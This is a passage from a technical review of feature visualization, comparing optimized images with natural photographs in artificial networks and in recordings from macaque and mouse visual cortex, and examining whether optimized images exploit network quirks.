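Comparing patterns is fairest when the optimized images and the photographs all have the same fixed norm. Higher contrast also tends to make photographs activate a unit more strongly, so the unit's strongest natural images probably have above-average contrast. Researchers can rescale all photographs to one norm before ranking them. Experimenters who show optimized images to animals match contrast for a similar reason.

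An optimized image can have higher local contrast than a photograph with the same norm. The squared norm is proportional to area times squared contrast, so a pattern that fills a quarter of the frame can have twice the contrast of a photograph that fills all of it. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) set the norm at half the average for ImageNet patches of the same size, because their optimized patterns tended to be in the centre. They measured pixel values relative to the average of each colour channel, and very few pixels fell outside the valid range.

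They also found that very different images with the same norm can strongly activate the same unit. In one layer of VGG-19, a convolutional network, they searched for sets of images that activated a unit strongly while differing from one another. They measured the distance between images by their activations in the previous layer. Compared with a search for activation alone, they could at least double the smallest distance between images in a set, and for some units increase it a hundredfold, while keeping the average activation above 90% of the maximum.

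An L2 penalty subtracts a cost for size instead of fixing it. The search maximizes

a(x) − λ‖x‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a network without biases, an image pattern that gives activation g at norm 1 gives kg at norm k. The best k is then g / 2λ, and the resulting activation is g² / 2λ. Halving λ doubles the activation, so the size of the gap is partly the researcher's choice. The penalty also exaggerates differences between units. If one unit's best pattern has g = 1 and another's has g = 3, their activations differ by a factor of nine, compared with three under a fixed norm.

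Limiting the pixel range allows higher activations than fixing the norm. In the earlier linear example, the best photograph has c = 0.4, and here its root-mean-square value is 0.25. The best image within the range sets every pixel to 0.5 or −0.5, matching the sign of its weight, so its norm is twice the photograph's. If the weights are normally distributed around zero, the image's cosine to w is about 0.80. The relative activation is then 2 × 0.80 / 0.4 = 4, compared with 2.5 under a fixed norm.

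Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. As Nguyen and colleagues describe, a search can subtract it from the activation to encourage smooth images. If total variation is the sum of absolute differences, TV(x), it also grows in proportion to contrast. In a network without biases,

a(kx) − λTV(kx) = k · (a(x) − λTV(x)).

Once the term in brackets is positive, more contrast always helps, so the search still needs a norm or pixel bound.

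The norm, the L2 penalty and the pixel range don't specifically suppress high-frequency patterns. The squared norm is proportional to the sum of the squared Fourier magnitudes, so fixing the norm fixes that sum but not how it is distributed across frequencies. For example, a fine checkerboard of pixels at 0.25 and −0.25 has the same norm as the photograph with root-mean-square value 0.25. Both the checkerboard and a smooth wave with the same norm that repeats every 100 pixels lie well within the pixel range. Total variation does distinguish these two patterns, since it is about 70 times as large for the checkerboard as for the wave.

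Images of ordinary size can therefore look like nothing in the training data. Hein and colleagues started from blurred noise images and changed each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to maximize a classifier's confidence. The resulting images had no structure resembling the training images. Even classifiers they had trained to be unsure about noise gave confident answers for some images close to noise.

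Methods that suppress high frequencies can also remove part of what a unit detects. *Feature Visualization* points out that total variation penalties and blurring discourage real edges along with noise. Blurring the image at each step is equivalent to an L2 penalty whose strength varies with frequency. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while keeping its edges, slightly reduces the loss of real edges. The later method MACO instead fixes the Fourier magnitude at each frequency.

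Some searches damp high frequencies in the gradient instead of the image. This changes the path of the search and may change which local maximum it reaches, but it doesn't rule out any image. A high-frequency pattern can still form if the gradient keeps pointing toward it.

### Objectives that reward direction

A search can also stop rewarding size in the network's response. Let h be the vector of activations in a layer, and let the unit be a direction v, with activation h · v. For a single neuron, v is 1 at that neuron and 0 elsewhere. In a network without biases, doubling the image's contrast doubles h · v, but it leaves the cosine similarity unchanged:

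cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖).

*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) used this objective to visualize directions for concepts such as "car" and "horse" in a ResNet-50. Maximizing the cosine alone often produced high-frequency artifacts like those in adversarial examples, so the researchers had to add random rotation, scaling and cropping to the search. High-frequency patterns can therefore arise even when the search doesn't reward a large response. This fits Borowski and colleagues' finding that stopping at ordinary activations did not make images look natural.

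Cosine similarity can also favour images that barely activate the unit. Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, give this as their reason for combining it with the dot product. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, had used the same combination to draw maps of the activation patterns that a million images produce in InceptionV1. Their objective is

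(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ = (h · v) · cosⁿ(h, v).

An invented layer of three neurons shows the difference. The target is the first neuron, and n = 4.

| Activations h | Dot product | Cosine | Mixed objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| (10, 5, 5) | 10 | 0.82 | 4.4 |
| (15, 20, 0) | 15 | 0.60 | 1.9 |

The dot product ranks the last image first, even though that image activates another neuron more. The cosine ranks the first image highest, although its activation is only 1. The mixed objective ranks the middle image first, which activates the target strongly and the other neurons less.

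The code in *Simple Activation Atlas*, a notebook that reproduces the maps, differs slightly from the formula. It uses n = 4 but does not divide by ‖v‖, so its direction term is not a true cosine. It also raises any value of that term below 0.1 to 0.1. Without this floor, the objective would be almost flat for an image whose activations are nearly perpendicular to v, giving the search little guidance.

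The mixed objective still rewards size. It equals ‖h‖ ‖v‖ cosⁿ⁺¹(h, v), so for a given direction of h it grows in proportion to ‖h‖, whatever the value of n. In a network without biases, doubling the image's contrast doubles the objective, so the search still needs a bound on image size.

Hamblin and colleagues used the mixed objective to test which combinations of activations InceptionV1 can produce. For each pair of neurons, they optimized images for 60 different proportions of the two activations. One pair in an early layer responded to gratings of opposite orientation. Photographs rarely activated both neurons, and optimized images barely did either. Other pairs were also rarely active together on photographs, but optimized images could activate both neurons.

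## Images that drive cortical neurons beyond their best photographs

Measuring an artificial unit's response to its optimized images is not an independent check on them, because the search for those images used the same network. If an image scores high only because of a quirk in the network, measuring it again gives the same high activation.

Experiments on animals can provide an independent check. Researchers record a living neuron's responses to photographs and train a network to predict them. They then optimize an image to excite this model and show it to the animal. The optimization uses only the model, so an image that relies on a peculiarity of the model should fail to excite the neuron.

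If n(x) is the neuron's average response to an image x and m(x) is the model's prediction, the model's error is e(x) = m(x) − n(x). Training keeps this error small on photographs, but gradient ascent on m can raise either n or e. In a hypothetical example, the best photograph produces 50 spikes per second, as the model predicts. For the optimized image, the model predicts 90 but the neuron fires at 65. The predicted increase over the photograph is 40 spikes per second, but the actual increase is 15, and the other 25 are the model's error.

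Firing rates have a true zero, unlike logits. But many neurons fire even without a stimulus, so a ratio of firing rates depends on whether the researcher subtracts this background rate.

### Evolving images from a neuron's own responses

Ponce and colleagues used XDream on macaque monkeys, optimizing images for real neurons instead of artificial units. They recorded mainly from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing where many neurons respond to faces, bodies or places. The monkey looked at a fixed point while each image appeared for 100 milliseconds. Each image's score was the number of spikes 70 to 200 milliseconds after it appeared, minus background firing.

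Each search began with 40 random grey textures. In every generation, the genetic algorithm kept the ten best codes and made 30 new ones. A search lasted up to 250 generations, or about 7,500 different images, and took one to three hours. The researchers mixed in reference images to check whether the neuron's responses drifted during the search.

In 45 of 46 searches across six monkeys, the response to the synthetic images changed significantly. The average rise was between 25 and 84 spikes per second, depending on the monkey, while the average change for the reference images was between −11 and 9. The strongest responses to synthetic and natural images differed significantly in 25 searches, and the synthetic image produced the stronger response in 24 of these, or about half of all searches.

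At one site where photographs drove a stronger response than evolved images, the difference was four spikes per second, or 3.7% of the site's maximum rate. Those photographs showed a member of the animal-care staff in a mask and gown, and the evolved images somewhat resembled that person.

The natural images numbered 108 in some searches and 2,550 in others, far fewer than the 1.4 million photographs XDream's images were compared with in artificial networks. Noise can also inflate the result, because the highest of thousands of noisy responses tends to overstate the neuron's true response to that image. For one neuron, Ponce and colleagues repeated the measurement two days later, with 10 to 12 presentations of each image. The best images from late generations still produced stronger responses than the best from early generations, so noise alone did not explain the improvement.

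This neuron's evolved images showed a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. Five of the ten photographs that activated it most strongly showed the head and torso of a monkey. To test such resemblances, the researchers ranked tens of thousands of natural images by how closely their activations in AlexNet's fc6 layer matched those of an evolved image. They then showed neurons in three monkeys the ten closest images, ten from the middle of the ranking and the ten farthest. The neurons responded more strongly to the closest images than to the other two groups, and most strongly to the evolved images.

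Photographs that share more with the evolved image also excite the neuron more, which suggests that the image reflects a real preference. Ponce and colleagues suggest that evolved images may lie further along a neuron's tuning than anything the animal would normally see. They also found that the order in which synthetic images excited the neurons, from weakest to strongest, changed more with position, size and rotation than the order for natural images did. The response to an image that closely fits a neuron's preference could well be more sensitive to such changes.

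The researchers checked the method in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision, where neurons typically respond to edges of a particular orientation. The orientations in the evolved images correlated with the neurons' separately measured preferences at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data.

These searches used the responses of the same neuron they were trying to excite, so they do not test transfer. They could in principle exploit that neuron, just as image optimization can exploit an artificial unit.

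### From a network to macaque V4

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, tested transfer by using a network to design images for V4, an area between V1 and IT. The images pushed the activity of the targeted sites beyond naturally occurring levels. They say "sites" because one electrode may record several neurons.

Their preliminary report, *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis* (2018), gives the design and the counts for two monkeys. The researchers recorded responses to 640 naturalistic images, each showing a computer-rendered object on an unrelated photograph. They fitted a mapping from AlexNet's third convolutional layer to the responses at each recording site. For each site, they ran 700 steps of gradient ascent from five random starting images and showed the resulting images to the monkeys on later days.

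At 41 of the 62 reliable sites, at least one of the five optimized images produced a stronger response than all 640 naturalistic images. At 13 more, the best optimized image fell short of the strongest naturalistic image by less than 5%. If optimized images were no better than the others, the chance that one of the five would rank first among all 645 would be 5/645, or less than 1%, so we would expect this at fewer than one of the 62 sites on average.

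With only 640 images, though, the natural maximum is easy to beat. If responses are Gaussian, the expected maximum is about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean for 640 images, compared with about 4.9 for a million.

The 2018 report doesn't mention matching the contrast of the optimized images to that of the naturalistic ones, so contrast may explain part of the excess. In a harder version of the task, Bashivan and colleagues searched for images that would excite one site while keeping all the others at baseline, and 19 of the 62 sites exceeded their natural maximum when targeted. This is some evidence against an effect of contrast, since higher contrast would probably excite many sites at once, but it doesn't rule one out, because control over the other sites was only partial.

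### Mouse visual cortex with matched contrast

Walker and Sinz (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, controlled for contrast directly. On the first day, they showed a mouse 5,000 photographs and recorded more than 2,000 neurons in V1. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network on the responses and optimized an image for each of 150 neurons. On the following days, they showed the mouse these images and recorded the same neurons. They gave all the optimized images the same mean brightness and root-mean-square contrast.

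To find the best photographs, the researchers cropped 5,000 new ones to the optimized image's size and location, matched their contrast to it, and ran them through the model. They then showed the mouse the patch with the highest predicted response. They also compared the optimized image with a linear model's best image and with the best Gabor pattern, a small striped patch that textbooks treat as the ideal stimulus for V1. The table gives neuron counts for each comparison.

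| Compared with the optimized image | Neurons tested | Optimized image stronger | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model's best image | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The comparison with the linear model covers five mice, and the other three comparisons cover one mouse. If the search succeeds, the optimized image is guaranteed to activate the model more strongly than the photograph does. In the mouse, the optimized image activated 76% of neurons more strongly than the cropped photograph did, and the difference was significant for 35%.

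Walker and Sinz also used the model to predict how often photographs come close to the optimized image's activation. On average, 1.6% of the 5,000 photographs exceeded half of that predicted activation, and 0.04%, or two photographs, exceeded three quarters of it. For a neuron with at least one photograph above three quarters, the predicted relative activation is below 1.33. This is a smaller gap than the goldfish logit's 1.79, even though far fewer photographs were tested.

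The model's predictions correlated with the neurons' real responses to the optimized images at 0.68 on average. This shows that the model often ranked the images correctly, but it is weak evidence of how far the responses exceeded those to the best photographs, because halving every real response would leave the correlation unchanged.

The model also selected the photographs, and the one it ranked highest may not be the one that most strongly activates the real neuron. The 76% could therefore overstate how often the optimized image activates a neuron more strongly than any of the 5,000 photographs. The choice of neurons also matters, because Walker and Sinz tested only those that responded reliably and that the model predicted reasonably well.

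The best photographic patches closely resembled the optimized images, with the same corners, curves and checkerboards. This is evidence that the neurons really do prefer such patterns, which photographs match in part. When the researchers used both the optimized images and the linear model's images as linear filters, the linear model's images predicted responses better. The optimized images excited the neurons more strongly because of the nonlinear part of the neurons' response, not because they were better linear filters.

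*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), a later experiment in mouse V1, used a model to design variants of an optimized image that kept its predicted activation. The control images changed the optimized image in random directions and were closer to it in pixel values than any of the variants. In the living neurons, these controls produced only 55% of the response that the variants did. The model had therefore correctly predicted which changes to the optimized image a neuron tolerates, as well as the neuron's response to the image itself.

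The V4 and V1 experiments show that some super-stimuli reflect a real preference, because neurons that played no part in the search also responded more strongly to them. They do not show this for artificial units whose images have not been checked this way. Unlike an unrestricted search on a single network, Walker and Sinz's search also blurred the image and used four networks at once, which suppresses patterns that work on only one of them.

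Researchers could run a similar test on an artificial unit by training a second network to predict the unit's activation on photographs, optimizing an image to maximize the predicted activation, and showing that image to the original unit. If it activated the unit more than the strongest natural image did, the result would not depend on the second network's errors. However, the original unit might still not be processing the image normally.

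### Photographs at both ends of the response

A model can also overestimate responses to ordinary photographs. In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) trained models of V4 neurons and ran 500,000 natural images through them. For each neuron, they picked the ten images with the highest predicted responses and the ten with the lowest, then showed these images to a macaque.

The ten strongest of 500,000 images are the top 0.002% by predicted response. In the real neurons, the median response to them was higher than the responses to 98.5% of randomly chosen photographs, so about 1.5% of random photographs drove a typical neuron more strongly. Noise explains part of this, since chance raises some of the measured responses to random photographs. But the result shows that responses can fall short of predictions even for in-distribution images, and the same kind of prediction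 error may be the cause when an optimized image falls short.

The images with the lowest predicted responses reached only the 5.5th percentile and suppressed firing below the level for a blank grey screen. Gondur and colleagues call these images anti-preferred and found that their features are as vivid as those in the preferred images. By contrast, after the ReLU, most units in the middle and late layers of ResNet-50 respond strongly to a few images and weakly or not at all to the rest.

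This suggests another way an optimized image could activate a neuron more strongly than photographs do. A photograph with the neuron's preferred feature may also contain something that suppresses the neuron, and an optimized image can leave that out. Gondur and colleagues used gradients to synthesize preferred and anti-preferred images, but they show these only for model neurons. Their recordings confirm the model's choice of photographs but do not show a response beyond the natural range.

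*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) also describes both the strongest and weakest responses, using models of macaque V1 and V4 neurons. The researchers synthesized images for the highest and lowest predicted activation and screened more than a million natural images for comparison. In V4, both methods gave coherent patterns for high and low activation, such as contours, textures and combinations of colours. These comparisons identify features linked to strong or weak firing in a model, but they don't measure how much a synthesized image would excite the living neuron.

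### Predictions that nobody has tested in the brain

The fourfold gap in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (May 2026) is also a prediction, because the researchers optimized images for seven brain regions on a model and did not scan anyone looking at them. TRIBE v2 predicts a signal measured roughly in standard deviations, so the optimized image's 0.339 for the fusiform face area is about a third of a standard deviation above average. The portrait's 0.080 is very low for a region known for its response to faces. The ratio may be large partly because the model, which was trained on responses to video, predicts a weak response to a still, grey portrait.

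All five searches for the face area produced facial features, including eyes, noses and outlines of the mouth or jaw. The researchers ranked the five by predicted response, but in the figure showing them, they replaced one image with the clearest face their method had produced. The search with the highest predicted response apparently did not produce the most face-like image, so a higher prediction is a poor guide to how well an image shows the region's known preference.

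The middle temporal area, whose neurons typically need moving stimuli, had the highest predicted response of the seven regions, 0.490. The images optimized for it are static, with radial or diagonal streaks that resemble frozen motion. The model may have learned that such streaks accompany motion in video. Only a brain scan could show whether the real area responds to them as strongly. The image optimized for V3, an early visual area, had a higher predicted response in V4 (0.251) than in V3 (0.179), although the search penalized responses outside the target.

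Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, aimed for more realistic images. Their method uses brain scans of eight people who each viewed about 10,000 photographs. It works in four steps:

1. CLIP converts a photograph into a list of numbers that describes its content.
2. A second network compresses this list into a code. Its training pulls the codes of photographs that strongly excite a brain region towards one centre, and the codes of those that suppress it towards another.
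3. To raise the region's response, the method moves a photograph's code towards the first centre.
4. An image generator turns the changed code into a new picture.

The method needs no separate search for each image. For the fusiform face area, it raised the predicted response by 0.891, compared with 0.976 for BrainACTIV, an earlier method. Its images were closer to real photographs, scoring 153.7 against BrainACTIV's 256.4 on a standard measure where lower is better. In four of the other six regions, its predicted increase was at least as large as BrainACTIV's.

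Zhao and Wang obtained these numbers from another network that estimates brain activity. The numbers are changes in predicted response, not comparisons with the strongest photograph, so they don't establish that the images are super-stimuli. Zhao and Wang propose showing the images to people in later experiments.

### Testing an image on a second model

Testing an optimized image on a second model of the same neuron could be easier than recording from the neuron. If the image's high predicted response depends on a peculiarity of the first model, the second should predict a much smaller advantage over the best photographs. If both models predict a large advantage, the prediction might still depend on an error they share, particularly if they have the same architecture or training data.

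Walker and Sinz built a weak version of this check into their search. They trained four networks of the same design from different random starting weights and followed the average of their gradients, so the image had to raise the networks' average prediction. Averaging also reduced high-frequency noise. Zhao and Wang tested their images with a predictor fitted to a different person's brain and describe the method as robust across people. That test compares corresponding regions in two brains rather than two models of one neuron.

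Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, compared models of the same V4 sites built from 38 networks. They fitted each network's activations to the sites' recorded responses to naturalistic images, then tested how well the resulting models predicted the recorded responses to images synthesized in the earlier V4 experiments.

The model based on ResNet-50 predicted 85% of sites well on naturalistic images, with a correlation above 0.6. On synthetic images, it predicted only 38% well, and for 40% of sites the correlation was below 0.4. A model that predicts responses to photographs well can therefore still predict responses to optimized images poorly. When Ren and Bashivan fitted the model to the synthetic images instead, its predictions improved for those images but barely transferred to naturalistic ones.

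These correlations do not show whether an optimized image exceeds the second model's natural maximum. A model could rank the synthetic images badly and still predict a strong response to all of them. A direct test would be to compute the activation of the AlexNet-optimized image on the ResNet-50 model of the same site and divide it by that model's natural maximum.

The choice of the second model also matters. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples often predicted responses to the synthetic images substantially better than ordinary networks did, although the most resistant were not necessarily the best. If the second model is an ordinary network and gives an optimized image a low activation, that model may be wrong. ResNet-50 predicted responses to synthetic images poorly at many V4 sites, even though those images, generated with a different model, drove most of the sites beyond their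 natural maximum.

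## Whether the network processes optimized images as it does photographs

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether optimized images activate the same earlier units of InceptionV1 as photographs do.

### The layer-by-layer check

They studied output units because researchers know in advance what each one should respond to. For example, the optimized image for "cat" should activate neurons that respond to paws, as photographs of cats do.

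The researchers picked 10 ImageNet classes at random and made 10 optimized images for each, using the method from *Feature Visualization*. They compared these with ImageNet validation photographs that the network classified correctly. To compare two images, they computed the Spearman correlation between the activations each produced across all neurons in a layer. The correlation is 1 if the order of the neurons from least to most active is the same for both images, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

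InceptionV1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, and the largest produces 802,816 values for each image. Comparing all photographs this way would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the researchers used ten classes and a sample of the image pairs.

They put the average correlations for each layer on a common scale:

score = (s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

Here s_opt is the correlation between optimized images and photographs of the same class, s_same is the correlation between photographs of the same class, and s_diff is the correlation between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means that optimized images correlate with photographs of their class as strongly as those photographs correlate with one another, and a score of 0 means that they correlate only as strongly as photographs of different classes do.

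The score stayed close to 0 over roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity, the Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, gave the same result.

Stronger activations alone cannot explain the low scores, because the Spearman correlation depends only on their rank order. If an optimized image activated every neuron ten times as strongly as a photograph did, the correlation between the two would be 1.

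The score for any single layer is less reliable than the overall trend. In some layers, photographs of the same class are hardly more alike than unrelated ones, so the formula divides by a very small number. If s_same and s_diff differ by 0.02, a change of 0.005 in s_opt moves the score by 0.25. The researchers left out layers where the difference was below 0.01 and smoothed the scores over seven neighbouring layers.

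The rise in the last third is partly a product of the search, which raises one logit. The last layers feed into that logit almost directly, so neurons there that raise it have to be active whatever happens in earlier layers. The rise may also be absent in other networks. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) mapped the activations in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 for five dog breeds. The photographs formed five clusters, but optimized images made with a similar method all fell on one point away from those clusters.

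### Controls for unfamiliar images

A reviewer asked whether optimized images score low only because they are out-of-distribution, so the researchers repeated the analysis with two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of ImageNet's classes, and standard networks lose roughly 10–15% in accuracy on these photographs. NINCO contains only objects outside those classes.

For each set, they recomputed s_same and s_diff from its own photographs and kept the old s_opt. If unfamiliar images generally made the network's processing inconsistent, s_same would fall and the optimized images would score much higher on the new scale, but their scores did not rise this way. Except in the last few layers, the network still processed two photographs of the same class from a new set far more similarly than it processed an optimized image and an ImageNet photograph.

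*Don't trust your eyes* concludes from this only that either distribution shift plays no role, or optimized images are much further from ImageNet photographs than NINCO photographs are.

A much larger shift is plausible. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates that natural images of one class vary along only about 20 dimensions. The images that a standard ResNet-50 confidently assigns to a class vary along more than 130,000 of the input's 150,528 dimensions, one for each pixel value. Most of the images that the network confidently classifies as a goldfish, for example, are therefore nothing like a photograph.

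The control also has a weakness, because it compares NINCO photographs with one another rather than with ImageNet photographs. Two photographs of an unfamiliar object could activate the same neurons as each other, but different neurons from the ones familiar objects activate. A stricter control would compare photographs from ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet, directly with ImageNet photographs.

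An artificial origin alone is unlikely to be the explanation, since *CoSy* found similar output activations for generated images and photographs. But it compared only output activations, so activations in earlier layers could still have differed.

### From different processing to exploitation

Low similarity in two thirds of the layers suggests exploitation but doesn't establish it, because the correlation includes every neuron in a layer, even those with no influence on the logit. An optimized image could activate the neurons that influence the logit in the same way photographs do and differ only in the others.

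The network could process an optimized image differently from a photograph because the optimized image is simpler. Olah and colleagues argued in *Feature Visualization* that optimization separates what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies it. A photograph of a cat may also show a sofa and a wall, and an optimized image without them will not produce some of the activity that photographs usually do.

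A hypothetical example shows how much this could lower the score. Suppose a layer's activations for a photograph are the sum of three uncorrelated patterns. All photographs share the first, only photographs of the same class share the second, and the third is specific to the photograph. The Pearson correlation between two photographs is then the share of the variance from the patterns they have in common. An ideal simplified image produces only the class pattern, so its correlation with a photograph of the class is the square root of that pattern's share of the variance.

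| Invented layer | Variance shared by all photographs | Variance shared by the class | s_diff | s_same | Correlation of simplified image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Late | 10% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 1.49 |

In the early layer, the simplified image scores almost as low as an unrelated photograph, even though it contains exactly what photographs of the class have in common. In the late layer, it scores well above 1. A faithful simplification could therefore produce low scores in early layers and higher scores in later layers, similar to the pattern in InceptionV1.

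The researchers accept that optimized images may differ from photographs in low-level features, but they expect similarity in the middle layers because neurons there respond to parts of objects. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much of the activity in those layers is specific to a class. Researchers could test this by cutting objects out of photographs, placing them on a plain grey background and computing the same score. If the cut-outs also scored near 0, a low score would not be evidence of exploitation. If they scored near 1, a missing background could not explain the result for optimized images.

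The position of features also affects the correlation, because the check compares individual neurons and each neuron covers one place in the image. An eye in the top left corner and an eye in the bottom right therefore activate different neurons. Objects in photographs are often near the centre, but optimized images can scatter parts across the frame. Averaging each channel over all positions before computing the correlation would show whether the same features are present, wherever they are in the image.

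*Feature Accentuation* (2024) used the same kind of check on images that start from a photograph instead of noise. The search maximizes

a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖,

where x₀ is the starting photograph, h is the vector of activations in a fairly early layer, and λ sets how strongly the search holds these activations near the photograph's. The study made accentuated versions of 1,751 photographs from 50 classes for each of five values of λ. It compared them with other photographs of the same class, leaving out the one each search had started from.

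With a moderate λ, the accentuated images resembled photographs of their class more than those photographs resembled one another. Optimizing for high activation can therefore produce an image that the network processes much like a photograph. The penalty directly causes some of the similarity in early layers, but it does not directly constrain later layers.

The invented early layer gives a similar result. An accentuated image that keeps everything in the photograph but doubles the class pattern scores about 1.4. We would therefore expect a score above 1 from an image with more of what the unit normally responds to.

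Without the penalty, similarity fell towards that of ordinary optimized images, even though the search still started from a photograph. This suggests that an unrestricted search tends to produce images that the network processes differently from photographs. It doesn't show how much of the final activation depends on that difference, because the search may also change the activity of neurons that have little effect on the logit.

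An image can score high without showing what the unit responds to. *Don't trust your eyes* gives the example of training photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A unit might respond only to the grass, but a realistic optimized image of a cow on grass would pass the check and suggest that the unit detects cows.

*SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) reports much clearer cases of exploitation in OpenCLIP and DINOv3, two networks that represent an image as a vector and are widely used to judge how similar images are. Images optimized so that their vectors match a target, such as the vector for the caption "a photo of an Irish water spaniel", look like blank white canvases with a few coloured dots.

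In OpenCLIP, these nearly blank images had an average cosine similarity of 0.331 to their class caption, compared with 0.267 for real photographs. For 94% of the images, the intended class was the closest match among 1,000 classes. In DINOv3, their median similarity was also higher than that of photographs (0.637 against 0.610), but their mean was lower (0.537 against 0.580). Simplification can't explain these results, because the images show no recognizable part of the object.

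Gupta and colleagues also blended the nearly blank images with photographs of the same class. As the photograph's share of the blend increased, similarity to the target often dropped sharply, then recovered as the blend neared the photograph. They conclude that the two kinds of image reach the target by different routes. The drop is weaker evidence for this than the near-blankness of the optimized images, since a blend of two photographs might also match the target less well than either photograph does.

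These examples show that networks can respond strongly to images with none of the expected content, but many optimized images for InceptionV1 do contain recognizable parts of objects.

### A narrower gap in adversarially trained networks

*Don't trust your eyes* reports that optimized images usually activate units substantially more than natural images do. The paper gives no ratios like those from the XDream tests, but it compares a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training alters photographs to mislead the network and trains it to classify them correctly anyway. Here, the alterations could change each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its full range.

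In the adversarially trained network, the activations for optimized images and photographs were closer together. For some units, a photograph produced a slightly higher activation than the optimized image, so the optimization had not found the unit's maximum.

Adversarial training can narrow the gap because units in ordinary networks may add up a great many tiny changes. Suppose a linear unit has a weight of 0.001 or −0.001 for each of 150,528 pixel values. Changing every value by 4/255 in the direction that helps adds

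0.001 × 150,528 × 4/255 ≈ 2.4

to the activation, although a person would barely notice the change. If the best photograph produces an activation of 4, the altered version reaches 6.4, a relative activation of 1.6. Gradient ascent can collect such gains at every step.

Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, define robustness as the property that small changes to the input do not cause large changes to the output. Mathematically, this calls for a small Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest number L such that

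|a(x) − a(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all images x and y.

If p is the best photograph and M its activation, the relative activation of the optimized image satisfies

r ≤ 1 + L‖x\* − p‖ / M.

A smaller L therefore lowers the upper limit on the gap, if M does not shrink with it. Dividing a linear unit's weights by ten also divides both L and M by ten, so the relative activation stays the same. Adversarial training should reduce L relative to M, because it rewards a network for responding less to small alterations while still recognizing the photographs.

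The gap in practice may still be far below this limit. Adversarial training directly controls the network's behaviour only near the training photographs, and a search that starts from noise can end far from them. The optimized images for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 still looked clearly different from photographs.

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) applied activation maximization to a robust ResNet-50, a standard ResNet-50 and a standard VGG-16, and compared the images that gradient ascent found from the same starting images. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) explains that robust networks might give clearer images because they have fewer directions in which a search can raise the activation with adversarial patterns.

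The narrower gap suggests that sensitivity to small alterations contributes to the gap in ordinary networks. This evidence is indirect because adversarial training also changes what a network learns, so the same unit in the robust and standard networks differs in more than its sensitivity.

### What a maximum reveals about a unit

Even if the network processes an optimized image as it does a photograph, the image only shows where the unit's activation is highest. *Don't trust your eyes* proves that one can infer very little from this about the unit's activation for other images.

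Two hypothetical units, A and B, respond to stripes. Unit A's activation stays at 0 until stripes cover half the image, then rises steadily to 10 as they cover the rest. Unit B's activation rises steadily from the start, reaches 10 when stripes cover half the image, and stays there.

| Share of the image with stripes | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 5 |
| 50% | 0 | 10 |
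| 75% | 5 | 10 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |

A fully striped image gives the maximum for both units, and an image without stripes gives the minimum. Someone who knows only these two images and their activations has to make the same prediction for both units. For an image half covered in stripes, that prediction will be wrong by at least 5 for one of them. Always guessing 5 would do just as well in the worst case.

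The theorem extends this to many kinds of function. For any unit and any method of predicting activations, there is a unit with the same extreme images and activations for which the prediction is wrong by at least half of the activation range on some image. No method can even guarantee a correct answer about whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This remains true if the observer knows that the unit belongs to a trained neural network.

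If the observer knows that the unit's Lipschitz constant is small enough, they can use the optimized images to tell which extreme an activation is closer to. This is another possible advantage of robust networks.

The bound on the image also affects whether different units have different optimized images. Suppose two linear units each see two pixels, with weights (3, 1) and (1, 3). If pixel values must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the optimized image for both units is (0.5, 0.5), and both reach an activation of 2, although the image (0.5, −0.5) gives 1 for the first unit and −1 for the second. If the image's norm is fixed instead, each optimized image points in the direction of its unit's weights, so the two images differ. *Don't trust your eyes* likewise notes that regularizing the search could make such simple functions predictable.

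The same kind of proof applies to a unit's strongest photographs, because two units can share their top ten and respond very differently to other photographs.

The theorem is a worst-case result. The counterexamples in the proof are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but nobody knows how often training produces them. Optimized images can still be informative about typical units. In experiments by Borowski and colleagues, people who saw a unit's optimized images then chose which of two photographs activated it more strongly. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

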